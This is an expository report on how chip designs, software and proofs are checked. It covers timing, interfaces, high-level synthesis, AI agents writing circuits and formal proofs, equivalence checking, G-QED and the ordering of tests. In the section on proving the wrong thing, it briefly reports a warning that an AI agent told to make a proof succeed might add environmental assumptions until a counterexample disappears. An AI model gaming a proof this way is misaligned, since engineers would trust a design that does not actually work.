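A common clock slows a circuit down, because every addition takes as long as the slowest one. In a random 64-digit addition, the longest run of carries typically covers only five or six positions, but the clock must allow for all 64. The analysis can also be too strict. It ignores signal values, so it may reject a design because of a path that no input ever uses. Engineers can mark such a path as an exception, but if they are mistaken, the software will miss a real fault.

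Large chips have several clocks, and a signal that crosses from one to another can arrive at any moment, even while a register is storing it. Path-by-path analysis doesn't cover these crossings. Designers therefore allow crossings only through a few well-understood circuits, which usually delay the signal by a couple of clock ticks.

### Blocks with fixed interfaces

A clock lets engineers check timing separately from function, but the function of a whole chip is still too large to check at once. If two blocks have a million possible states each, the pair has up to a trillion. To reduce the problem, engineers fix the interface between the blocks and check each block against that interface instead of against its neighbour.

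A common interface uses two signals. The sender raises "valid" when it has an item to send, the receiver raises "ready" when it has room, and the item moves at any tick when both signals are up. The sender must hold the item steady until then. Any two blocks that follow these rules should be able to exchange data, however long either takes. A supplier can therefore check a block once and sell it to many customers.

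The interface takes up circuit area and time. Suppose the "ready" signal travels too far to arrive within one tick, so an engineer adds a register halfway. The sender now learns one tick late that the receiver is full, and may already have sent another item, which is then lost. Wang (2026) uses a change of this kind as an example in *Between Spark and Silicon* and notes that a short test without awkwardly timed pauses can miss the loss. A spare storage slot fixes the problem but adds area and may add delay.

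Designers also lose flexibility. If a product needs two items per tick and the interface allows one, the team must accept the lower speed or change and recheck both sides of the interface. Some suppliers sell generators that can produce a block in many sizes, but Wang notes that a property checked for one configuration does not automatically hold for the others.

### Sound blocks that fail together

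An interface protects two blocks from each other only if it covers everything they share. Suppose a chip contains a processor and a network block, and each has passed all its own tests.

Software resets the network block while the processor is halfway through sending it a message. The network block restarts empty and treats the second half of the message as the start of a new one. Both blocks follow the "valid" and "ready" rules at every tick, but the rules don't specify what happens to a message when only one side restarts.

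Shared memory can cause a similar failure. The processor writes a message to memory and then sets a flag to show that the message is complete. If the memory system delivers the flag before the message, the network block sends whatever the memory contained previously.

The blocks also share a power supply. If both begin heavy work at the same moment, the voltage may dip and slow every gate nearby. A path that passed timing analysis at the expected voltage can then be too slow for the clock, even though the logic of both blocks is correct.

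Software can connect blocks in ways their designers did not foresee. For example, a network block might have a status register that clears when read. This works well when only one program reads it, but if two programs do, the first read clears the signal that a message has arrived, and the other program may wait forever.

Wang lists resets, queue limits and software-visible registers among the boundaries where different people's assumptions accumulate. Tschand and colleagues make a related point about AI design tools, which usually get feedback on one stage at a time although a failure at any stage can undermine much earlier decisions. Engineers can add a rule to an interface after two blocks fail together, for example by requiring a block to finish all its transfers before it restarts. But they can only write rules for shared resources they have thought of, so they still have to test the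 assembled chip.

### Writing at a higher level

Designers can also give up control over individual clock cycles. In high-level synthesis (HLS), they describe the computation in C or C++, and a compiler assigns operations to cycles and generates the RTL. They can test that code as an ordinary program, which avoids much of the slow simulation that RTL needs.

This shifts much of the checking from individual designs to the compiler. If the compiler always preserves a program's meaning, nobody has to check the schedule of each new circuit. A compiler bug, however, may put the same fault into many designs. A firm can thoroughly test each new version of the compiler, or compare every piece of RTL with the C++ it came from. The comparison is harder than one between RTL and gates, because the C++ has no clock ticks to line up with the circuit's.

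In September 2026, Ding and colleagues tested whether AI agents design faster circuits in RTL or in C++. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol nine tasks from language models, data retrieval, robotics and matrix multiplication. For each task, the agent received a specification, a correct but slow C++ program, one example test and a description of the interface. It had up to five one-hour rounds to produce a fast design for an FPGA.

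A design counted as correct if it passed a hidden set of tests, which the researchers expanded until they exercised every branch of the C++ program. The agent learned after each round whether it had passed, which leaked a little information about the tests, but five rounds leave little room to exploit it. A valid design also had to fit within 60% of the FPGA's resources. The researchers simulated the RTL in both arms of the experiment rather than simply trusting the compiler.

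The C++ route gave a valid design in all 18 combinations of task and model, and direct RTL did so in 15. All three failures came from Gemini. If the two routes were equally reliable, three failures would all fall on the RTL side about one time in nine, so this is only weak evidence that C++ is more reliable. In the 15 combinations where both routes worked, the circuits designed in C++ were on average 2.31 times as fast as those written directly in RTL (geometric mean). The weaker model gained most from C++, with its speedup on six tasks rising from 40% of the stronger model's when both wrote RTL to 95% when both wrote C++.

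For the circuit that removes duplicate boxes, Gemini needed only two compiler instructions to process 256 boxes at once. The compiler turned the C++ into 43,914 lines of RTL. The resulting circuit ran 12 times as fast as the 378-line version that Gemini had written directly in RTL, but it used about 118,000 of the FPGA's logic elements instead of 5,454. GPT-5.6 Sol did better in RTL, by a factor of 1.78 on this task and 1.85 on another small one.

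The agents then edited the compiler's RTL, which raised the average advantage over direct RTL to a factor of 2.62. That figure covers only 13 combinations, which averaged about 2.16 before editing, so the edits made the circuits roughly a fifth faster. But even a reliable compiler gives no assurance about edits made to its output. The largest gains came when an agent discarded the generated RTL and wrote its own, which gives up the restriction altogether.

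Ding and colleagues ran each experiment once and measured the speed of the circuits but not the effort of checking them. One of the researchers has a financial interest in AMD, which makes the compiler and the FPGA. The results suggest that an agent can work in C++ without producing slower circuits, at least on larger tasks. Whether working in C++ reduces checking overall depends on how far engineers can trust the compiler.

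### How much evidence a change voids

Designs keep changing after their first check, and each change can invalidate earlier results. For example, a timing report for last week's layout doesn't show whether this week's layout meets its timing requirements. In November 2026, Zihao Wang, an independent researcher, proposed that engineers measure "revalidation locality", or how much of the earlier evidence a change invalidates. Wang's method is to record what each piece of evidence depends on and discard every piece that depends, directly or indirectly, on something that has changed.

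The size of an edit is a poor guide to how much checking it requires. Suppose a chip's checks take 100 hours in total. The team simulates the whole chip with simple models replacing the RTL of the divider and the buffer, and separately checks that each block matches its model. The divider also has its own reserved area on the chip, with fixed limits on when signals enter and leave.

| Check | Hours | Depends on | Reset edit (1 line) | Divider rewrite (3,000 lines) |
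|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divider matches its model | 6 | divider RTL, divider model, reset rule | void | void |
| Buffer matches its model | 6 | buffer RTL, buffer model, reset rule | void | kept |
| Whole-chip simulation | 60 | both models, processor RTL, reset rule | void | kept |
| Divider layout and timing | 4 | divider RTL, reset rule | void | void |
| Layout and timing elsewhere | 20 | buffer RTL, processor RTL, reset rule | void | kept |
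| Layout of a purchased memory | 4 | memory layout, factory rules | kept | kept |

The one-line edit changes the rule for how every block responds to a reset, so it voids 96 hours of checking. Rewriting the whole divider voids only 10 hours, because the fixed interface and the reserved area keep the effects inside that block.

The method is safe only if the list of dependencies is complete. If the new divider draws more current, it may slow down its neighbours through the shared power supply, which has no entry in the table. The team would then wrongly keep the 20-hour timing result. Wang therefore recommends rerunning everything from time to time to find any missing dependencies.

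Evidence from earlier checks can also become outdated even if the design hasn't changed. *SCALE* (2026), a paper on repairing layouts below 2 nm, describes a block that had passed every rule in an earlier draft of the factory's rules but showed numerous errors under the latest draft.

According to Wang, keeping such records is worthwhile when it takes less work than the checking it saves. If it took five hours per change in the example above, it would be worthwhile for the divider rewrite, where it saves 90 hours, but not for the reset edit, where it saves four. Wang's own example is a project with 20 units of drafting, 10 of review and 70 of checking. Drafting 20 times faster makes the project 1.23 times as fast, or 3.08 times if the team also repeats only a quarter of the checks and uses 4 units of work to keep records.

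These figures, like those in the table, are invented. Wang's framework is a proposal, and its accompanying program tests the bookkeeping on made-up records, with no real design tools or chips. Nobody has measured how much evidence typical edits leave intact. Wang accepts that a careful list of dependencies may be so broad that most real changes behave like the reset edit, in which case keeping the records would take more work than it saves.

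## Proofs, and the specifications they rest on

Design rules reduce the number of cases a checker has to consider, but the checker still does all the checking. If the producer supplies a proof, most of the work moves to the producer. Finding a proof may take years, but a simple program can confirm that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule.

### A small program that checks large proofs

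One such rule is that "A" and "if A then B" together give "B". A program can recognise a step of this form whatever A and B mean. In Lean, the language of OpenAI's proof about 3-SAT, a fairly small program called the kernel does this checking. A person, a search program or an AI agent can write the proof by any method, including guesswork. Lean then breaks the proof into elementary steps, and the kernel checks each one. A careless or dishonest producer gains nothing, because the kernel rejects any proof with a false step.

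Someone who trusts the proof checker still has to read the statement being proved, the definitions it uses, and any assumptions. The checker must also be free of serious bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, since fixed, that let Lean accept a short, invalid proof of the theorem. Running a second, independently written checker guards against most such bugs.

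### Equivalence checking, step by step

The producer that chip firms distrust most often is their own synthesis software, so they run an equivalence check on each result. Take one position of an adder, with input digits *a* and *b* and incoming carry *c*. Suppose the RTL computes the outgoing carry with the formula from the specification, and the software has built a different circuit that reuses *a* ⊕ *b* from the sum:

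RTL: *ab* + *ac* + *bc*

Gates: *ab* + *c*(*a* ⊕ *b*)

The tool then works as follows:

1. It pairs each register in the RTL with its counterpart among the gates, mostly by name. The logic between registers has no memory, so the tool can compare one piece at a time and let the registers hold any values.
2. It feeds the same inputs to both versions of a piece and joins their outputs with an "exclusive or" gate, which outputs 1 only if the two versions disagree.
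3. It runs some random inputs through both versions and notes which internal signals always agreed. These are probably matches, but not yet certain ones.
4. Starting from the inputs, it asks a SAT solver to prove each match. If *a* and *b* are equal, both carry formulas give *a*. If they differ, both give *c*. No input can make the formulas disagree, so the tool treats the two carries as one signal from then on.
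5. It continues until it reaches the outputs. If it finds an input on which they differ, it gives that input to the engineer as a counterexample.

Each position of a ripple-carry adder has three incoming binary digits and therefore eight cases. Checking a 64-digit adder one position at a time means checking 512 cases, compared with 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible pairs of inputs.

The method depends on the matches in step 3. Multipliers are notoriously hard to compare because two correct ones may add up their intermediate results in different orders and have hardly any internal signals in common. If an engineer moves logic from one side of a register to the other, the pairing in step 1 fails. The tool can also raise a false alarm because it allows combinations of register values that the real chip never reaches. An engineer then has to show that those combinations are impossible.

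### Proof-carrying code and translation validation

In 1996 George Necula and Peter Lee of Carnegie Mellon University applied the same idea to software from strangers and called it proof-carrying code. In one of their examples, an operating system lets users install small programs that pick out network packets. The system's owner publishes a safety policy, for instance that a program may read only the packet and its own working memory. A supplier sends a program with a proof that it obeys the policy.

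The owner's checker first works out from the program itself what must be true for it to be safe. It then checks that the proof establishes exactly this, which stops a supplier from attaching a sound proof about some other program. The check took a few milliseconds for programs of this kind. It covers only the safety policy, so a program that safely picks out the wrong packets will pass.

Translation validation, which Amir Pnueli and colleagues proposed in 1998, uses a separate program to compare each compiled program with its source. Equivalence checking does the same for synthesis. This lets the compiler change freely. Xavier Leroy's group instead proved that the C compiler CompCert preserves the meaning of every program, but with that approach every new optimisation needs a new proof. However, a translation validator sometimes fails to recognise a correct translation, which leaves the engineer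 without a proof of it.

### The Pentium and the Core i7

Arithmetic circuits were among the first parts of commercial processors that firms paid to have proved correct, partly because of a flaw in Intel's Pentium. In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, noticed that a Pentium computer gave wrong results for some divisions. The flaw cost Intel about half a billion dollars.

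The Pentium computed quotients one base-four digit at a time, using digits from −2 to 2. It chose each digit by looking up the leading digits of the remainder and the divisor in a 2,048-cell table. Five cells that should have contained 2 contained 0.

Intel estimated that about one in nine billion random divisions would give a wrong result. A division took about 39 clock cycles, so a finished 60 MHz chip could do nine billion in under two hours. A simulator running 1,000 cycles a second would have needed 11 years to do the same number.

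A proof doesn't depend on luck with the inputs. If the chip picks a digit that is slightly too low, later digits can make up the difference, but only up to a point:

2/4 + 2/16 + 2/64 + … = 2/3

So after each step the remainder must be at most two-thirds of the divisor. Suppose that before a step it is 2.5 times the divisor. The digit 2 leaves 0.5, which is within the limit, but the digit 0 leaves 2.5, which no later digits can correct. Checking this condition for every cell that a division can reach, over all the values that lead to it, covers all possible divisions.

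Intel went on to use proofs alongside tests, and for the Core i7 of 2008 it replaced most tests of one part of the chip with proofs. In a 2009 paper, Roope Kaivola and colleagues at Intel described how they verified the execution cluster, which carries out all the processor's basic operations, and dropped coverage-driven testing of it entirely. The project took about 20 person-years. They concluded that full proof can compete with testing "under the right circumstances". The execution cluster suits proof well because the correct result of each operation is mostly settled before design begins. Intel still tested the rest of the processor.

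### The seL4 kernel

Also in 2009, a team at the Australian research centre NICTA finished a proof of a whole operating-system kernel, the program that controls what every other program may do. The kernel, seL4, has only 8,700 lines of C, but the proof that this code meets its specification took about 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of C. The team reported spending 2.2 person-years on designing and writing the kernel and about 20 on the proof. Nine of those 20 went into tools and general results that later projects could reuse, and the team estimated that proving another kernel of this kind would take six person-years.

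The proof uncovered 144 defects in the C code, in addition to the 16 already found through ordinary use, testing and automatic code analysis.

Changes to the kernel took considerable work, though not in proportion to their size. One new system call that combined existing ones took a day to write and less than a week to prove. Another change affected under 5% of the code but broke assumptions throughout the proof, and the team spent about a person-year repairing it. The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and about 600 lines of assembly code were correct.

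Few products can justify nine years of proof for each year of programming. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) still found considerable disagreement about whether such proofs are practical beyond a few costly, life-critical projects.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

AI has since made proofs much faster to produce, and the best evidence comes from mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ if *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995 in a 129-page paper that took months to check. Formalizing such a proof means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step, and mathematicians had expected this to take years. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has £1 million over five years for a project whose stated goal was only to reduce the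 theorem to results known in the 1980s.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presents a complete formalization that AI agents wrote in 11 days in August. Buzzard writes in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that he compiled the code and that "it checks out". Compiling the proof checks it mechanically, and on a machine with 96 processor cores this took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Lean's entire mathematics library.

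*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that 1,000 agents did it again two months later in 28.7 hours. They used a third as many output tokens as the first team and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. They had a head start because Anthropic gave them 60 milestone statements to prove, the necessary definitions, and 47 lemmas from the first proof. The first team had needed a researcher's direction and a platform that tracked which pieces were still unproved. Earlier attempts without that platform had failed because the agents lost track of the project.

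The longest formalization so far is of the classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof that mathematicians have found all of these groups fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom, 2026) reports that Axiom Math staff directed dozens of agents, which finished the formalization in 24 days. The work also exposed a flaw in one published argument. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues avoided it by taking a different route, as they explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

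| Proof | Lines | Who wrote it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (2009) | 200,000 | people | about 20 person-years |
| Fermat, first run | 13 million | dozens of agents | 11 days |
| Fermat, second run | about 1.9 million | 1,000 agents | 28.7 hours |
| Finite simple groups | 43.1 million | dozens of agents | 24 days |

At the seL4 team's pace of 10,000 lines a year, one person would need 1,300 years to write the first Fermat proof. That comparison greatly exaggerates the gain, because the agents wrote more than they needed to, as the second run shows. About 2.5 million of the 13 million lines were generated boilerplate, and Anthropic concedes that the code is not yet ready for the community's library. It is also unclear how much money was saved, and Buzzard wonders whether Anthropic spent more than his £1 million. But the agents did save an enormous amount of time, and Axiom has already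 moved on to reference works. *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* covers 7,500 pages of algebraic geometry in some 16 million lines, which other proofs can import.

### Why software and chips are harder

The published results on software and hardware are more modest. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from the formal methods firm Galois, reports that Anthropic's coding agent, then new, could complete many complex proof steps by itself but needed an expert to manage the whole project. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this result is a lower limit on what they can do now.

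In chip design, much of the work has gone into having language models write assertions, which are short properties that a tool can test or prove. Zheng and colleagues say a useful assertion must be valid code, express the intended requirement, and refer to the right signals at the right clock ticks. A tool can easily confirm that the code is valid, but it can also prove an assertion that misstates the requirement. Such a proof is sound, but it doesn't show that the design does what the team intended. In the systems that Zheng and colleagues survey, conventional tools still supply the evidence of correctness, and the language models mainly help specify what to check.

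Agents that can formalize Fermat's Last Theorem could probably handle many of the proofs that engineers need. But the agents had a published argument to follow, and according to Buzzard the formalization adds nothing to it mathematically. Most engineering projects, such as the design of a new processor, have no such argument to work from.

Mathematicians had also agreed for centuries on what the theorem states. Anyone who understands whole numbers and powers can read it in a minute and see that the Lean version matches. The specification of seL4 is about 4,900 lines long, more than half the length of the C code, and somebody had to decide what each line should require. Most products don't have a complete specification at all, and requirements change while the work is going on. (Mathematics has some of this difficulty too. To trust the theorem about finite simple groups, a reader has to check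 that the definitions describe the right groups, including 26 that fit no general pattern.)

A few engineering specifications are nearly as settled as a theorem. An international standard defines the result of every floating-point addition, including five rounding modes and five kinds of exception. Siemens sells a ready-made set of properties based on it. *G-QED for Pre-Silicon Verification*, a slide deck by Chattopadhyay, Devarajegowda and Fadiheh, reports that the product cuts verification of a floating-point unit from months to days. One of the three works for Siemens, so this is partly a vendor's figure. A full proof is possible only in restricted cases, and engineers have to set parameters where the standard is ambiguous. Still, a designer whose adder has passed 918,000 tests could learn much more from such a proof than from another million tests.

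### Proving the wrong thing

A proof can be valid and still say little about whether the design will work. One way this happens is that the property is vacuous, meaning that it holds only because the situation it describes never arises. Suppose an engineer writes this property for an arithmetic unit, modelled on one in Siemens' ready-made set:

*If the unit starts an operation with code 01, the correct sum appears three ticks later.*

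Suppose an engineer writes the property "if the operation code is 01, the output is the sum of the inputs" and sets the tool to consider only codes that are in use. The designers later change the code for addition to 10, leaving 01 unused. The tool then reports that the property holds, because an "if" statement can only be false when its condition occurs. The property would hold even for an adder that always outputs zero. Engineers guard against this by also having the tool search for an example in which the condition occurs. If the tool proves that there is none, the property is vacuous. Engineers can also break the adder deliberately and see whether the proof still succeeds, as in mutation testing.

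Assumptions about a design's surroundings can cause similar trouble. Suppose a team tries to prove that a buffer with four places never loses an item, and the tool finds a counterexample in which six items arrive in a row. The neighbouring block never sends more than four in a row, so the team adds that as an assumption and the proof goes through. A year later someone improves the neighbouring block, which now sends up to eight. The proof still goes through because it assumes the old limit, but the buffer loses items. The team can guard against this by also proving that the neighbouring block never sends more than four in a row, since that proof would fail after the change.

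Wang warns that an AI agent told to make a proof succeed could add assumptions about the design's surroundings until they rule out the counterexample. Wang therefore proposes that the agent have no authority to change the assumptions, and that every change require separate approval.

A specification can also omit a requirement altogether. The 219-word document that Verkor gave its design agent required the processor to average no more than 1.5 clock cycles per instruction. Krishna and colleagues found that without this line, the agent sometimes produced a significantly worse processor that handled branches and forwarding poorly. Forwarding means passing a result straight to the next instruction so that instruction doesn't have to wait. Such a processor can still match the reference model on every instruction, because the model specifies what each instruction computes but not how many cycles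 it takes. At 1.48 GHz, going from an average of 1.5 cycles per instruction to 2.5 would reduce the processor's speed from about 990 million instructions a second to about 590 million.

The document also required the agent to get the highest benchmark score it could, and a processor that wastes cycles scores badly. The document therefore arguably contained the requirement already, but "as high as possible" sets no threshold for passing. Once the document gave a number, the agent added a cycle counter to its tests to check that it had met the target.

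Even an explicit requirement can have several meanings. Wang's example is "preserve throughput", which could mean one item per tick, a certain average rate when items arrive in bursts, or a limit on how long each item takes. If an agent picks one meaning for both the design and its tests, the two will agree but may both be wrong.

### Bugs in proved systems

It is hard to say how often such errors occur in practice, but Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues looked for them in three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). Each system keeps copies of the same data on several servers, which is difficult to program because messages can arrive late, twice or never. All three came with computer-checked proofs. The researchers found 16 bugs in more than eight months of reading and testing.

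| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proved protocol code | 0 | |
| Specification | 2 | no guarantee that a request takes effect exactly once |
| Verification tools | 3 | the tool could report success for an incorrect program |
| Code connecting the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | the server crashed when a request arrived in two pieces |

Chapar's proof assumed that the network delivers every message exactly once, but the servers exchanged updates over UDP, which may drop or repeat messages. Suppose one client stores "no news" under a key and then replaces it with a question. A second client reads the question and stores a reply under another key. If the network delivers the first update again, "no news" overwrites the question. A third client can then see the reply but not the question, which the proof was supposed to rule out.

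In Verdi, the connecting code passed each request as a line of text. A client could put a line break inside a key, and the server would treat the rest of the key as a second request. After one such request, ordinary clients received the wrong values.

IronFleet's main gap was that its specification did not require each request to take effect exactly once, although users would normally expect this. A server that added two to a counter when the network repeated a request to add one could therefore have passed the proof. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the IronFleet paper, treats this as an example of a specification that may be too weak.

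These results still support the use of proof. Protocols are the hardest part of such systems, and mature systems without proofs have many protocol bugs. Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for protocol bugs in the verified systems and found none. The parts that did contain bugs usually amount to a few hundred lines, a tiny fraction of the code that the proofs assume is correct, so engineers know where to concentrate their tests. The team wrote testing tools for these parts that can find 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. However, three research prototypes and 16 bugs are a small sample, and a firm that took more care over the connecting code might have fewer bugs.

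### Checking a design against itself

Engineers can find some bugs without specifying the right answer. If a calculator gives two different answers to the same sum, at least one is wrong. Chattopadhyay, Devarajegowda and colleagues (2023), in *G-QED* (Generalized Quick Error Detection), turned this observation into a formal method for chips.

A small circuit might have one register and three actions: set the register to a number, add the product of two numbers to it, or output some complicated function of it. The register can reach 8 either by being set to 8 or by being set to 4 and then adding 2 × 2. If the circuit then gives different outputs in the two cases, it has a bug, which a tester can find without knowing the function. A formal tool can search every sequence of actions, up to some length, for two that leave the same value in the register but lead to different outputs.

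Real designs start new actions before old ones have finished, so it is hard to tell at which tick an action reads the register. G-QED avoids the question by comparing three copies of the design:

1. The first copy receives a sequence of actions and then idles until all of them have finished. The tool records the values in its registers.
2. The second copy receives the same sequence, followed immediately by the action under test.
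3. The third copy reaches the recorded register values by any other route, idles, and then receives the action under test.

The outputs of the second and third copies must match. Chattopadhyay and colleagues adapted one example from a real bug. A queue had room for 15 items, but its "full" signal came on one item too late, so the sixteenth item overwrote an earlier one. This happened only if a neighbouring block stayed busy long enough. The second copy's queue overflows, so its output is wrong, while the third copy can reach the same register values with an almost empty queue and gives the right output.

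A consistency check misses a circuit that always subtracts when it should add, because the circuit is consistently wrong. *Effective Pre-Silicon Verification of Processor Cores* (2021) describes a subtler bug that escaped a related method because it affected both copies in the same way. G-QED therefore also checks that each action finishes within a time limit and that it gives the expected output when the tool tries it alone from a known state. The second check needs a specification, but only of single actions and not of everything that can happen when thousands of them overlap. *A Theoretical Framework for Symbolic Quick Error Detection* (2020) describes this kind of check on single instructions as much more tractable than the search for inconsistencies. Even a single action takes considerable effort to specify for floating-point arithmetic, though.

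Chattopadhyay and colleagues tried the method on two AI accelerators close to production. Both had already passed verification sign-off, with 100% code and functional coverage.

| Design | Conventional verification | G-QED | Bugs that only G-QED found |
|---|---|---|---|
| First accelerator | 140 person-days | 13 person-days | 4 |
| Second accelerator | 230 person-days | 8 person-days | 5 |

G-QED also found all the bugs that the conventional work had found in earlier versions. Of the nine new bugs, five were in the RTL and four came from inaccuracies in the specification. An inconsistency can expose a bad specification because it may show that an output depends on something the specification leaves out.

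This is impressive, but the second accelerator was a derivative of the first, so the comparison covers little more than one design. The researchers were also testing their own method, and one of them worked for Siemens, which sells formal verification tools. Chen and colleagues recommend combining G-QED with AI that writes RTL to reduce the human work of checking, but their endorsement is not independent, because Subhasish Mitra of Stanford University co-wrote both papers.

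Size is the main limit. Slides by Chattopadhyay, Trippel and colleagues describe the method as thorough for designs of up to half a million gates and sequences of about 100 clock cycles, or a tenth of a microsecond at 1 GHz. A counter that overflows after 1,000 steps would exceed that limit. The proof that the three checks are sufficient also assumes that a design's outputs don't depend on how long it has been idle. All 44 designs in the study met this assumption, but a design that enters a sleep mode to save power may not.

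Designers also have to list the registers that each action depends on. If they leave one out, the tool may report a bug that isn't there. If they add one that the action shouldn't depend on, such as a running count of past actions, the tool will compare only histories with the same count, so it may miss a bug that appears only at a certain count. The method also can't supply a missing requirement. A processor that wastes the same number of cycles on every branch is consistent, so it will pass unless somebody has set a time limit tight enough to rule it out.

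## Sharing out scarce checks

A method such as G-QED can cut months of checking to days, but an AI agent can design a simple processor in hours. A firm that uses such agents may soon have more designs than it can check thoroughly, and must then decide how to divide its limited checking among them.

### Cheap tests before expensive ones

Suppose every candidate must pass two tests. Test A costs $1 and rejects half of all candidates. Test B costs $100 and rejects 90%. If A comes first, half of the candidates never reach B, and the average cost per candidate is:

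1 + 0.5 × 100 = $51

If B comes first, the average is:

100 + 0.1 × 1 = $100.10

The same candidates pass either way, so the order changes only the cost. For two tests with costs *c*₁ and *c*₂ and chances of rejection *r*₁ and *r*₂, running the first one first is cheaper when:

*c*₁ + (1 − *r*₁)*c*₂ < *c*₂ + (1 − *r*₂)*c*₁

This simplifies to *c*₁/*r*₁ < *c*₂/*r*₂. A firm with a longer list of independent tests should therefore run them in increasing order of cost divided by the chance of rejection. The ratio is 2 for A and 111 for B. This rule can put a more expensive test first. A $10 test that rejects half of candidates (a ratio of 20) should run before a $1 test that rejects only 1% (a ratio of 100).

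In practice, tests often overlap. If two cheap tests catch the same faults, the second rejects almost nothing once the first has run, and the firm may as well drop it. A test's usefulness therefore depends on its rejection rate among candidates that have passed the earlier tests.

Cheap tests also reject some sound candidates. Suppose one candidate in ten is sound, test B never makes a mistake, and the firm has $10,000 to spend. Test A still rejects half of all candidates, but it may reject some of the sound ones too:

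| Screening before test B | Candidates the firm can examine | Sound candidates it finds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 |
| A, which keeps every sound candidate | 196 | 20 |
| A, which rejects a fifth of the sound ones | 196 | 16 |
| A, which rejects half of the sound ones | 196 | 10 |

Even a fairly inaccurate first test is worth running here, because without it the firm would never have examined the other 96 candidates. If the firm had only 100 candidates, it could give them all test B, and any sound candidate that test A rejected would be a real loss.

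Chip designers use quick first tests when a proper measurement is slow. For example, software can compare ways of placing blocks on a chip by estimating the total wire length. It draws the smallest rectangle around the points that each wire must connect, and adds up half the perimeters. Tschand and colleagues explain that this estimate remains popular because it is fast and roughly tracks the results designers care about, although it ignores congestion, timing and the power supply. An AI agent that tries thousands of placements and keeps the one with the best estimate may therefore pick one that crams too many wires into the same area.

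### Millions of predicted crystals

Materials science has the same problem on a much larger scale. In November 2023, Amil Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind described GNoME, a system that searches for new crystals. A crystal counts as stable if its atoms could not reach a lower energy by rearranging into other compounds. GNoME estimates each candidate's energy very quickly with a neural network and passes the promising ones to a much slower quantum-mechanical calculation. It then trains the network on the results. The share of the network's selections that proved stable rose from under 6% at first to over 80% by the end.

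DeepMind reported 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with previously known materials. About 381,000 remained stable when also compared with one another. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures.

The next test is to make the material, which takes far longer. In the same month a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory described the A-Lab, in which robots mix powders, heat them and examine the products with X-rays. The team chose 58 targets from a public database of calculated materials, cross-checked them against DeepMind's data, and reported making 41 of them in 17 days. At that pace, one such laboratory would need about 300 years to attempt all 381,000 crystals.

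Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and their colleagues reanalysed the A-Lab's data and argued in 2024 that it had made no new materials. Their main objection was that the calculations gave each metal atom its own fixed place in the crystal, whereas in many real materials two metals share the same places at random. They thought about two-thirds of the products were probably disordered compounds that chemists already knew. Ordered and disordered versions of a compound can give very similar X-ray patterns, and the A-Lab's automated analysis was set up to find the ordered one. The expensive laboratory test therefore did not correct the calculations, because both relied on the same assumption. The Berkeley team defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do, and accepted that a human expert could analyse the patterns better.

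Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri of the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined DeepMind's list itself and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Thousands of entries contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium, which few manufacturers could use. Scanning a formula for promethium takes almost no effort, so by the ordering rule it should be the first check in a search for useful materials. DeepMind had screened for stability, which is only one requirement for a useful material.

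### Proteins designed by a language model

Protein designers also have to choose what to make in the laboratory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, reports tests of small proteins meant to attach to one of five target proteins. GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes, then specialised biology models supplied the amino-acid sequences and picked the candidates to test. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) reports that 35 (10.9%) of the 322 designs sent to the laboratory bound their targets.

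Success rates varied widely around that average. According to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), 18 of the 35 successful designs bound IL-17A and only one bound TrkA. If each target received about the same number of designs, the success rates ranged from under 2% to 28%.

The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported a rate of 19%. The two projects' rates are only loosely comparable because they used different targets and filters. The difference also matters less than it seems if laboratory tests are cheap, since a team needs about nine tests per binder at 10.9% and about five at 19%.

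The model succeeded much more often when it started from a known binder. In a second experiment, it generated new sequences for the binding loops of six small antibody fragments, and 128 of 182 (70%) bound. A team that needs a binder quickly may do better by modifying a known one, although it will then find fewer unexpected designs.

The binding test comes early and is fairly cheap. A drug must also avoid binding to other proteins, remain stable, have the intended effect and be safe, and oaoage notes that these properties are tested later. If three further tests each rejected two-thirds of the designs that reached them, about one of the 35 would remain.

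### More checking where a failure would do more harm

All the candidates above faced the same tests, which makes sense when a mistake in any of them would do similar harm. On an aircraft, however, a fault in the flight controls can kill everyone on board, while a fault in the entertainment system mostly inconveniences them. DO-178C, the standard that aviation regulators accept for airborne software, therefore divides software into five levels according to the worst effect a failure could have.

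The levels require different amounts of testing. Suppose a program opens an engine's thrust reversers, which slow the aircraft after landing, if this condition is true:

*the aircraft is on the ground, and either the pilot has pulled the lever or test mode is on*

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | Required coverage of the code | Fewest tests for the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
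| A | catastrophic, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | each condition changes the result by itself | 4 |
| B | hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | each decision goes both ways | 2 |
| C | major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | each statement runs | 1 |
| D | minor | 26 | none | 0 |
| E | none | 0 | none | 0 |

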